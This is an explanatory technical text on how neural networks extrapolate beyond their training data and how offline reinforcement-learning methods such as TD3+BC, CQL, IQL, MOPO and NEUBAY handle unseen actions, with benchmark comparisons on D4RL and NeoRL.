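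## Tests of what trained networks predict outside their data

The Q-networks in Spieler and Behnke's dog experiment gave nearly the same value to every episode by a better agent. By contrast, Q-networks trained on D4RL robot data gave values that kept rising as actions approached full motor power. The data did not determine either set of values, but both resemble general patterns in how networks extrapolate.

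### Straight lines

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Three such units, with weights chosen by hand, can imitate x² between 0 and 3:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

| x | x² | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 |
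| 100 | 10,000 | 494 |

Between 0 and 3, the error never exceeds 0.25. Above 2, all three units are active and linear, so their total is a line with a slope of 5. Below 0, all three units output zero.

Along any straight path, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear, because the network has a finite number of units and so a finite number of bends. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that trained networks become linear almost immediately outside their training data. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error, in an idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Along any straight path away from the origin, the slope of the predictions approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths,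 a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Such a network can predict accurately far from its training data only if the true function is nearly linear there too. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger, even for linear functions, when one input had the same value throughout the training data. A log that contains only presses of A has this gap, because the input that records which button was pressed never changes.

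How a network extrapolates depends on its activation function and depth. Networks of tanh units, which level off at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well but not other functions. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic well, but four-layer ones did not.

Xu and colleagues also explain why some networks that work on graphs, such as road maps, can handle maps much larger than any they trained on. The shortest distance from a starting point to a town can be calculated by adding each neighbouring town's shortest distance to the length of the road connecting the two towns, then taking the minimum of these sums. If the designer builds taking the minimum into the network, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. This depends on the designer already knowing what kind of rule applies.

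### A drift towards the average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of networks that process images and text moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best single prediction one could make without seeing the input. For squared error, that is the average of the training labels, and for a classifier trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs, it is a 70% probability of "cat".

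They tested this on eight datasets with three training losses. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two sets were to tell apart, the closer the original network's predictions were to the constant.

The explanation is that trained weights respond strongly to the patterns that familiar inputs produce, and unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants, so the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks from layer to layer until the constants determine most of the output. Suppose the constants alone give the average label, 0.7, and the signal normally moves the prediction up or down by up to 0.3. If only a tenth of the signal remains, every prediction lies between 0.67 and 0.73.

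This is a tendency, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues say they can't yet specify exactly when it occurs. They studied inputs with many dimensions and assumed that the mix of correct labels stays roughly the same. Adversarial inputs, deliberately altered to mislead the network, are an exception.

The two patterns are compatible because the inputs were unfamiliar in different ways. Xu and colleagues moved inputs ever farther from the origin, so the input values grew without limit, whereas a noisy photograph has pixel values in the usual range but in an unfamiliar arrangement. A command to a few motors is probably more like the inputs Xu and colleagues used, and a camera image more like the noisy photograph, although neither paper tested Q-networks.

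A drift towards the average isn't necessarily cautious. If a log comes from an excellent driver and its average value is 80, a network with this tendency would also predict about 80 for a skid it had never seen. Kang, Setlur and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the training task so that the constant answer the network falls back on is safe. In their tests, a correct label scored 1, a wrong one scored −4, and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common labels, always giving the same label scores −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on averages abstains. A designer can add an abstain option to a labelling task, but the approach works for actions only if some action is known to be safe and its value exceeds the average for the others.

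### Moving balls and missing speeds

A video model predicts thousands of pixels, so its errors are easier to see. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators from scratch on simulated videos of balls that moved at a steady speed, collided or fell in an arc. The generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the balls' speeds, and had to produce the rest.

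On new videos of steady motion with familiar sizes and speeds, the largest of the main models had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring velocities in the true videos by the same method. With sizes and speeds outside the training range, its error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range fell from 0.433 to 0.328 when the training set grew from 30,000 videos to 300,000, then rose to 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

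The position of the gap mattered more than the amount of data. When training covered only very slow and very fast balls, the model tended to turn medium-speed balls into slow or fast ones. It predicted most of the missing speeds correctly when the gap was narrower. For collisions, it could handle speeds missing from the middle of the training range, but it made large errors at speeds outside that range.

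In another test, all the training balls were fast, and half the videos were mirror images with the balls moving the other way. When the model had to predict the motion of a slow ball, the ball sometimes reversed direction partway through the video. Kang, Yue and colleagues conclude that outside its training data the model imitates a similar training example instead of applying a rule, and that the mirrored videos sometimes seemed the closest match.

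Another experiment tested which features determine what counts as similar. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls. Comparing features in pairs showed that colour was the most likely to be preserved, followed by size, velocity and shape.

This is the same problem as in the button B example, but with pictures. The rules "objects keep their shape" and "blue objects are square" both fit every training video and differ only in their predictions for objects that no video contained. The network was biased towards the second rule, while most people would choose the first. The order of priority among features may be specific to these generators and plain scenes, where colour fills the whole object and a difference in shape affects only its outline.

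### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang, Yue and colleagues made more complex videos, each with a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, giving 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and had people judge whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
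|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The six combinations in the first row included every pair of object types, so training on every pair was not enough. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24% of the time, so model size helped too.

The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the table alone can't show which of them mattered. But 0.6 million videos were enough for the familiar combinations, which suggests that variety mattered more than the number of videos. This supports the hope behind Levine and colleagues' cooking robot example, that a learner can combine parts of its experience in new ways, though the data must first contain many other combinations.

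The project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* reports a test in which a model was given each scene's starting positions and speeds, as numbers or as text, along with the frames. Outside the training range, adding the numbers made the model's errors slightly larger, and adding the text made them much larger.

These models took no actions as input and were trained only on video of simple simulated shapes. The results show that a network can predict familiar motion almost perfectly without learning the law behind it, but they don't show that models trained on far more varied video have the same limits.

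### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested more directly whether a network had learned a law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

In the simulation, Newton's law of gravitation determines every orbit. The force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

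They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. They got five different formulas from five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

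The comparison is somewhat unfair because the comparison model received the planet's mass directly, while the network could hardly have inferred it from the positions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. But the distance to the sun can easily be inferred from the positions, and three of the five formulas don't contain it, so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

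The team's tests with the board game Othello avoid this objection, because the list of moves determines the board. Networks trained to predict the next move chose a legal one at least about 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then trained them further on small sets of made-up labels that depended only on the board. If a network had learned to rely on the board, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to games that lead to different boards. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for the first property and 0.62 for the second. The same transformer without the next-move training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

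A further test suggests that the networks had learned which moves were legal rather than the full state of the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves. Predicting legal moves requires only that set. Accuracy on the original task is therefore poor evidence that a network will answer a new question correctly, even when one simple rule would answer both.

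Networks can recover the law of gravity when their designers supply part of the answer, as the designers of the shortest-path networks did. Vafa and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lemos and others, who built Newton's laws of motion into a network and then got the law of gravitation from orbital data.

### Actions in an unfamiliar part of Minecraft

More encouraging evidence comes from Dreamer 4, a two-billion-parameter world model of the video game Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of video of people playing. They gave some versions the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only part of the video, and measured how well the predicted frames matched real ones. In the table, 0% is the score of a model trained without any actions, and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them.

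| Actions available in training | Tested on | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | All areas | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | All areas | 85% | 100% |
| Main world only | Two other worlds | 76% | 80% |

The last row tests extrapolation. Minecraft's main world, the Overworld, has forests and oceans, and its two other worlds, the Nether and the End, look very different. The model saw video from all three but received actions only for the Overworld. It still predicted most of what the actions did in the other two.

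The gap in the model's data was narrower than the one for button B. Its training video showed players walking, turning and digging in the Nether, but the model was not given the keys they had pressed there. It had to combine which key means forward, learned in the Overworld, with how moving forward looks in the Nether, learned from the unlabelled video. When Hafner and colleagues left out the Nether videos, the predictions for the Nether were poor. The result is therefore closer to predicting a new combination of familiar objects than to predicting speeds outside the training range. The scores are also averages over what people did, so actions that players rarely take have little effect on them.

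In another test, a person played inside each model and attempted 16 tasks, such as building a small wall, each starting from a real frame. The person succeeded at 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and at 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. Dreamer 4 thus followed the player's choices much better than Oasis, which tended to complete a typical scene. In Oasis, large structures appeared after the player had placed only a few blocks.

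An agent trained inside Dreamer 4, with no practice in the real game, made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games and found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 games. It did better than plain imitation of the players, so the model was accurate enough to help the agent learn new behaviour. As precautions, Hafner and colleagues penalised the agent for moving far from an imitation of the players, and they trained the model's predictions on evenly sampled recordings, rather than ones selected for success, to keep the predictions from becoming too optimistic.

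### Robot data without failures

Robot recordings are often selected in the way that Hafner and colleagues avoided. According to *MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, nearly all training datasets leave out failed attempts. Most earlier tests measured how realistic the video looked, and the few that measured whether a model follows the actions it is given reported average performance rather than performance on failures.

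Suppose in every recording the gripper closes around a piece of fruit and lifts it. The rules "the fruit rises if the fingers enclose it" and "the fruit rises whenever the gripper closes nearby" both fit the data, but they give different predictions when the gripper closes two centimetres too far to the left.

Two examples from 2026 suggest that models can apply the second rule. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, gave a model the same starting image and actions as a real robot. The robot failed to grasp the fruit, but the model's video showed a successful grasp. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a robot arm succeeded with its original actions and failed with slightly altered ones, but the model predicted something like success for the altered ones too. A single example from each paper shows that the error occurs, but not how often.

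Other teams report better results. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows generated videos that correctly follow faulty actions to a failed attempt, and videos for action sequences that were not in the training data. *WALL-SS* (2026) starts from a single image, varies only the commanded action and generates futures that differ accordingly. It attributes this partly to training data with many deliberate interventions. These are the developers' own examples, so they too are little evidence of how often the models get such cases right. The explanation based on interventions fits the idea that when training data contain more varied actions, fewer rules fit the data, and what the network learns depends less on its bias.

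*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a limit on the narrower problem of predicting what a different action would have done under the same hidden disturbance. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres at full throttle and 6 at half throttle, but a current holds it to 8 metres at full throttle. No model trained only on what happened can determine by itself how far the boat would have gone at half throttle in that current, however much data it has. When the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, the paper adds the difference between the two predictions to the observed result, which gives 8 + (6 − 10) = 4 metres. On four simulators, this raised the R² of the estimates from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method relies on the prediction for half throttle, so it doesn't help if the boat has only run at full throttle.

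### When an ensemble agrees

Engineers often train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning that data are missing. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nearly the same problem as the two buttons. The log had many pulls of one lever, which paid half the time, and none of a second. The networks' predictions varied about ten times as much for the second lever as for the first, so their disagreement correctly indicated where data were missing.

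It worked because the data didn't make the networks agree about the second lever, so the random differences between them remained. But a bias that the networks share can remove those differences without any data. Suppose three ReLU networks fit x² well between 0 and 3, then continue in straight lines from the value 9 at x = 3, with slopes of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1. At x = 10 they predict 43.3, 44.0 and 44.7. These predictions differ by at most 1.4, but the true value is 100, so all three are about 56 too low.

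The drift towards the average could have the same effect. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found it consistently over five training runs, and the value that predictions drift towards depends on the training labels rather than on a network's random starting weights. Several networks could therefore predict almost the same average value for a very unfamiliar input, and their agreement would look like confidence. This is an inference from the study's result, as the study did not test ensembles.

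Disagreement thus can't reveal errors that come from the architecture, the data or the training method, which the networks normally share.

The amount of disagreement is right if the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Ni and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and others as evidence that the disagreement measure remains reliable when test data differ from training data. Researchers can run such a study by adding noise to labelled photographs, because the correct labels are still known. A log has no recorded outcome to compare with the forecast for a missing action, so researchers have to rely on good calibration elsewhere as indirect evidence.

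Aiming RENEW's questions at points of disagreement helped in the mazes but not on the continuous control tasks. High disagreement is a good reason for caution, but low disagreement is a much weaker reason for confidence, particularly far from the data.

### Smoothness and program length

Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor, also fills gaps with its bias, but it favors short programs. Given the values 0, 1, 4 and 9 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, a short program in most languages is "multiply x by itself", which gives 100 at x = 10. The ReLU network gives 44 because it continues the last slope. The short program is right if the numbers describe a falling stone, but the network's answer may be nearer the truth if they describe a motor close to its top speed.

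A preference for short programs also favors using one rule for several purposes. Once a program contains Newton's law to predict orbits, it needs only a few more bits to compute forces. The ideal predictor should therefore need few examples of forces, as long as the data include the masses. Training rewarded the orbit network only for accurate positions, and it learned to predict them without learning a law that carried over to forces.

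The mixture also keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, as it kept Dud after a million presses of A, while a trained network gives one fitted answer. Even a very unlikely hypothesis can matter for decisions. Suppose a robot has seen three metres of level floor, and the hypothesis that the floor ends there takes ten bits more to describe than the hypothesis that it continues, so its weight is about a thousandth as large. If going on earns 1 point and a fall loses 10,000, the expected loss from a fall is about 10 points, so the robot should stop. A network trained on the level floor will most likely predict more level floor, and four more networks trained the same way will probably agree.

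An ensemble is therefore only a rough substitute for the mixture. Its members usually have equal weight, and training tends to find the same kind of function each time. The mixture has the advantage of including functions with sudden exceptions, though their weight still comes from the prior.

The two biases may have something in common. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an essay written partly to help explain the simplicity bias of learning machines, weights each hypothesis by the chance that random code produces it, so a hypothesis can gain weight from having many programs as well as from having a short one. For example, 64 programs of 14 bits together have a weight of 64 × 2⁻¹⁴ = 2⁻⁸, four times that of a single 10-bit program. By analogy, training may more easily find a function that many settings of a network's parameters produce. The analogy is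 loose, because training adjusts the parameters step by step instead of drawing them at random. The essay also explains that its weights can differ from those based on the shortest program by more than a constant factor.

The choice of a network's units has a role similar to the choice of universal machine. ReLU and tanh units can fit the same data closely but predict different values outside it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, which units extrapolated well depended on the shape of the function beyond the data.

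## Benchmark comparisons of the remedies

Most offline methods limit how much a network's estimates for actions missing from the data can influence the policy, because choosing the network's units doesn't make those estimates reliable. They do this in different ways, each of which assumes something about the missing actions.

### Five assumptions about unseen actions

The simplest method keeps the policy near the data. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, an online algorithm in which a policy network learns to choose actions to which a Q-network gives high values. They added one term to the policy's training loss and report that the result, TD3+BC, matched the best offline methods of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a loss of this form, averaged over the recorded state-action pairs (s,a):

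−w Q(s,π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses, and w is a weight set by the engineer. The left-hand term rewards actions with high Q-values. The squared term is behaviour cloning (BC), or imitation, and it grows as the policy moves away from the recorded action. TD3+BC still allows unseen actions. As *SelfBC* (2024) explains, the Bellman target uses the value of the policy's own next action, whether or not that action is in the data. The method assumes that the Q-network can accurately estimate the value of actions close to the recorded ones.

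Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, adds a term to the Q-network's loss that lowers the values of actions with high estimates and raises the values of recorded actions. This reflects the assumption that a high value for an unseen action is probably a mistake.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from 2021, never evaluates unseen actions during training. Instead of taking the maximum value over all actions, it estimates a high value among the recorded ones by minimizing a squared error that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. For example, if two recorded actions in a state have values of 0 and 10, ordinary squared error gives an estimate of 5, but weighting underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates gives 9. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on the better ones.

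Ni and colleagues prove that exact methods that take the maximum only over recorded actions, as BCQ does in its ideal form, choose as if every unseen action led to the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this is equivalent to giving each unseen action a value of −100.

MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, train the policy inside an ensemble of world models. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

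r̂(s,a) − λU(s,a)

where U measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Versions differ in what they use for U. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions of how the state will change. MOReL is stricter. If the models' disagreement about an action exceeds a threshold, the simulated episode moves to a final state with a large penalty. Both methods assume that the models disagree where they are wrong.

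### The same motor under each method

Suppose a robot's task lasts one step, in which it sets a motor's power between 0 and 1. Every recorded attempt used a power of 0.4 and earned a reward of 10. A Q-network has learned this but extrapolates upwards by 0.5 for every further 0.1 of power, so it estimates a reward of 13 at full power.

TD3+BC divides Q-values by their average absolute size, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains, so that w has a similar effect on tasks with large and small rewards. That average is 10 here, which makes the loss

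−w × (estimate/10) + (power − 0.4)²

For MOPO, suppose two models both predict a reward of 10 at a power of 0.4, but at full power one predicts 11.8 and the other 14.2. The average at full power is again 13, and the standard deviation of 1.2 serves as U.

| Power | Estimated reward | Disagreement U | TD3+BC loss, w = 1 | MOPO reward, λ = 1 | MOPO reward, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10.00 | 0 | −1.000 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
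| 0.65 | 11.25 | 0.5 | −1.063 | 10.75 | 9.75 |
| 1.00 | 13.00 | 1.2 | −0.940 | 11.80 | 9.40 |

TD3+BC picks 0.65, the power with the lowest loss. MOPO picks full power with λ = 1 but stays at 0.4 with λ = 3. MOReL with a threshold of 0.4 would go up to 0.6, where the disagreement reaches the threshold. IQL would stay at 0.4, and so would CQL with a strong enough penalty.

These choices depend heavily on the engineer's settings. TD3+BC, for example, would choose 0.5 with w = 0.4 and full power with w = 2.4. None of the choices depends on what full power does, because the log is the same whether full power earns 13 or wrecks the motor.

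The methods also respond differently when both models make the same mistake. If both predicted 13 at full power, U would be zero and MOPO would choose full power however large λ was. TD3+BC would still choose 0.65 because its penalty depends on distance from the data. The weakness of this penalty is that it holds the policy back even when the models have good reason to agree.

### D4RL and NeoRL

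Researchers compare these methods mainly on simulated robots. The most popular tasks in D4RL (2020) use the walking and running robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. For each robot, D4RL has medium, mixed and medium-expert datasets, as in Sims and colleagues' experiments, and a "random" dataset collected by taking random actions. The datasets range from 100,000 to 2 million steps.

The score is

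100 × (return − random policy's return)/(expert's return − random policy's return)

so a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100. The experts aren't optimal, and scores can reach about 120.

D4RL also has harder tasks. In Adroit, a simulated hand and arm with 28 joints has to turn a pen to a target orientation, open a door or use a hammer, and the human demonstrations contain only 5,000 to 10,000 steps. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze. A route planner guided the robot during data collection, so the data mostly covers narrow corridors.

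NeoRL, from 2022, uses the same three walking and running robots, but its data come from low-, medium- and high-skilled policies that vary their actions less. The data therefore cover a narrower range of states and actions, which makes them more like records from a factory or hospital where people follow a routine.

The table gives the average scores that Ni and colleagues compiled for the 12 D4RL and 9 NeoRL movement datasets. It includes results from before 2025 for historical context.

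| Method | Year | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2020 | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| MOPO | 2020 | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| MOBILE | 2023 | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| ADMPO | 2025 | 81.0 | 64.0 |
| VIPO | 2025 | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| NEUBAY | 2025 | 80.1 | 64.7 |

All the methods except CQL use a world model. MOBILE is a later penalty method, and ADMPO's model can predict several steps ahead at once. VIPO trains its model to agree with both the recorded steps and values estimated from the data. NEUBAY, the method of Ni and colleagues, has no pessimistic penalty.

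Scores have risen, but small differences between them mean little because Ni and colleagues took most figures from other papers, whose training runs ranged from one to three million updates. MOPO's D4RL figure is for a version that MOBILE's developers tuned, while its NeoRL figure comes from the NeoRL paper, so the fall from 70.3 to 28.5 may reflect the tuning as well as the narrower data.

The ranking is different on the Adroit tasks, where IQL averaged 28.6, plain imitation 21.5, and MOPO only 13.5. ReBRAC, a 2023 descendant of TD3+BC, had the highest average, 35.2. Penalizing distance from the data, the crudest of the five ideas, therefore worked better on these tasks than penalties from learned models.

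### Averaging over possible worlds

All these methods discourage actions the agent is uncertain about. In 2022, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a Bayesian alternative, in which the agent prepares for every world consistent with its data and works out which one it is in once it starts acting. They described the problem as a task whose hidden state is the true model of the world.

A pessimistic learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the models it considers possible, while a Bayesian learner chooses the policy with the best average result across the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The Bayesian learner can choose policies that the pessimistic learner never would, particularly policies with memory.

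For example, suppose button A pays a coin half the time. Button B, which the log doesn't cover, pays either every time or never, and the learner gives these equal probability. With 100 presses, always pressing the same button earns 50 coins on average, whichever button it is. But the learner could press B once, then stay with B if it pays and switch to A if it doesn't. This earns 100 coins if B always pays and an average of 49.5 if it never does, only half a coin less than always pressing A. The overall average is 74.75 coins.

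The Bayesian learner starts with no more information about B than the pessimist. Its advantage comes from evidence it collects later, so it addresses missing data only where the possible loss from trying B is acceptable. If B might wreck the machine, one press could cost far more than half a coin.

Ghosh and colleagues' own algorithm followed this principle only in part. According to Ni and colleagues, it keeps an ensemble of Q-functions rather than world models and trains them on the lowest of their estimates, which reintroduces pessimism.

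Ni and colleagues released NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", in December 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026. They began with the two levers described earlier, one that paid half the time and one missing from the log. After training, each agent had 100 pulls on a machine where the unseen lever paid 1%, 30%, 55%, 70% or 99% of the time.

With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the agent always pulled the familiar lever, regardless of the other lever's reward. The Bayesian agent tried the unseen lever and then settled on the better one. It did much better than the penalized agent when the unseen lever was good, and slightly worse when the unseen lever was bad, because it had used some pulls to test it.

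The result depends on the ensemble's predictions for the unseen lever, which ranged from well below one half to well above it. If all the networks had predicted a low rate, the Bayesian agent would have had no reason to try the lever either. The random differences between the networks served as the prior, and they happened to be wide enough to give the agent a reason to try it.

### NEUBAY on 33 datasets

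For the robots, NEUBAY trains 128 networks on the dataset and keeps the 100 that predict held-out steps best. Each rollout starts from a recorded history and uses one network throughout, so the agent faces a single consistent world. The rollout stops when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its highest value on any recorded pair, or when the episode ends. The policy has a memory of the whole episode and trains on a mixture of real and simulated steps, with no penalty for uncertainty.

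Ni and colleagues tested it on 33 datasets and report new best average scores on 7, though only 3 of the gains were statistically significant. On Walker2d with medium data, the best score rose from 95.5 to 106.4, but on HalfCheetah with NeoRL's medium data it rose only from 81.0 to 81.1. They also list an increase from 74.1 to 91.3 on one of the pen datasets, but 91.3 is the best score only among methods with a world model, since ReBRAC scored 102.8 on the same data.

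They then grouped the datasets by the quality of the behaviour in them and by coverage.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This roughly fits the lever example. Staying close to the recorded behaviour misses a chance to improve on it when that behaviour is poor, but if it is decent and the data are narrow, departing from it offers less gain and more room for error.

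Pessimistic methods still do better on some of the narrow datasets. On Hopper with medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2, while the best pessimistic method scored 110.8. In the two largest AntMaze mazes, NEUBAY scored 0.0 and 0.5, while LEQ, which trains on deliberately low estimates of value, scored 58.6 and 60.2.

Comparisons between whole algorithms can't isolate the effect of pessimism, because the algorithms also differ in other ways. Ni and colleagues therefore also added uncertainty penalties to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. On the D4RL movement tasks, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a moderate one and 57.4 with the heaviest. The right penalty for a single dataset could help a great deal, raising the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze, however, even the smallest penalty cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four mazes that NEUBAY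 could sometimes solve. LEQ's success in AntMaze must therefore come from something other than this kind of penalty.

It is less clear that the agent's ability to adapt explains the scores. When Ni and colleagues removed the policy's memory, the average fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's movement tasks but rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL's. Memory had a large effect only in AntMaze, where the average without it was 1.3. On most of the walking and running tasks, the benefit seen with the levers was small or absent. Rollout length made a much larger difference.

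### Short and long rollouts

Janner and colleagues kept rollouts short so that model errors had little time to build up, and methods such as MOPO usually simulate only one to five steps. NEUBAY's rollouts were longer, with a 75th-percentile length of 64 to 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes. When Ni and colleagues lowered NEUBAY's disagreement threshold so that rollouts stopped after roughly one to ten steps, its average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Scores were close to zero on 16 datasets, and the Q-values were far too high.

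Both policies make sense once one separates the two sources of error. The estimated value of an action at the start of an H-step rollout is

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_H + γ^H Q

where the r̂ terms are the simulated rewards and Q is the network's estimate of everything after the last step. An error in Q reaches the start of the rollout multiplied by γ^H. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.95 for 5 steps and 0.08 for 256. If Q is 100 too high, the estimate at the start is therefore about 95 too high in the short rollout and 8 too high in the long one.

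In contrast, the error from simulated rewards grows with rollout length, because a longer rollout contains more of these rewards and its later states are less accurate. Suppose the reward error grows steadily with each step, reaching 0.1 after 100 steps in a good model and 1 in a poor one. If all the errors have the same sign, the total error at the start of the rollout is as follows.

| Steps | Q too high by 100, good model | Q too high by 100, poor model | Q too high by 5, poor model |
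|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| 64 | 54 | 66 | 16 |
| 256 | 15 | 80 | 72 |

Long rollouts work best when the model is good and the Q-network is unreliable, while short ones work best when the model is poor but pessimism keeps the Q-values nearly right. The usual advice to keep rollouts short comes from methods in the second situation. NEUBAY has no penalty to lower its Q-values, so it has to rely on its model for more steps. This also fits Sims and colleagues' finding that short rollouts can fail even in a perfect model, because they end in states whose values the learner never trains.

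Ni and colleagues prove a bound with the same γ^H factor, but their bound is on the error relative to the policy's value in the learned model. It therefore excludes the model's own errors, so long rollouts are safe only if something else controls those errors.

NEUBAY has two such controls. Its stopping rule ends a rollout when it reaches unfamiliar states instead of after a fixed number of steps, and layer normalisation inside the world model limits how far the predicted state can move in a single step. Without layer normalisation, the largest prediction errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered the D4RL average to 65.9.

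Pessimism doesn't require short rollouts, however. MOReL can simulate up to 500 steps because it ends the episode with a penalty wherever the models disagree, without using the Q-network to estimate later returns. Ni and colleagues also discuss ADM-v2, a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps with an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt performance when it was weak. A strong penalty discourages the policy from going where the model is inaccurate, so the added steps do less harm.

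### Trials that offline learning forbids

Each method has settings, such as w, λ or rollout length, that can change the policy considerably, as the motor example shows. For most of these scores, researchers chose the settings by running the trained policies in the real environment (here, the simulator) and keeping the best. An engineer who turned to offline learning because trials were dangerous or expensive couldn't do this.

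For each D4RL movement dataset, Ni and colleagues tried NEUBAY with 15 combinations of two settings and reported the result for the combination that performed best in the true environment. They say that this is common practice and that replacing it would make the method more practical.

Reporting the highest score among several policies can inflate results. If 15 policies were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 9 points too high on average.

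Tuning can determine whether a method works at all. Ni and colleagues' AntMaze comparison includes results for MOBILE from two other papers. MOBILE scored 0.0 in all six mazes with one team's tuning and averaged 28.9 with another's.

Jackson and colleagues argue that many offline papers study a different problem, in which one trains several policies offline and then picks one through online trials. The number of trials varies and papers rarely report it, so their scores aren't comparable. Jackson and colleagues propose counting the trials and treating the range of settings as part of the method, so that nobody can choose a new range for each task.

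In their test, they train 20 policies for each method and dataset, with settings drawn at random from the method's range. They then repeatedly draw 8 of the 20 and simulate an engineer who can run only a limited number of trials, each consisting of one episode with one policy. A standard algorithm selects the policy for each trial, and the method's score is the true average return of the policy that looks best when the trials run out.

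None of the ten methods compared did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first on five datasets for at least one number of trials, and IQL did so on four. Three of the methods used world models: MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, which adds CQL's penalty to a world model. Outside the walking and running tasks, none of the three ranked above sixth or beat plain imitation, whatever the number of trials. Their developers had originally tested them only on the walking and running tasks, so their settings may have suited few other tasks.

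The world models may not be the main cause of this failure. Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's model with ReBRAC's policy training method, and the combination beat the older model-based methods on most of the nine datasets.

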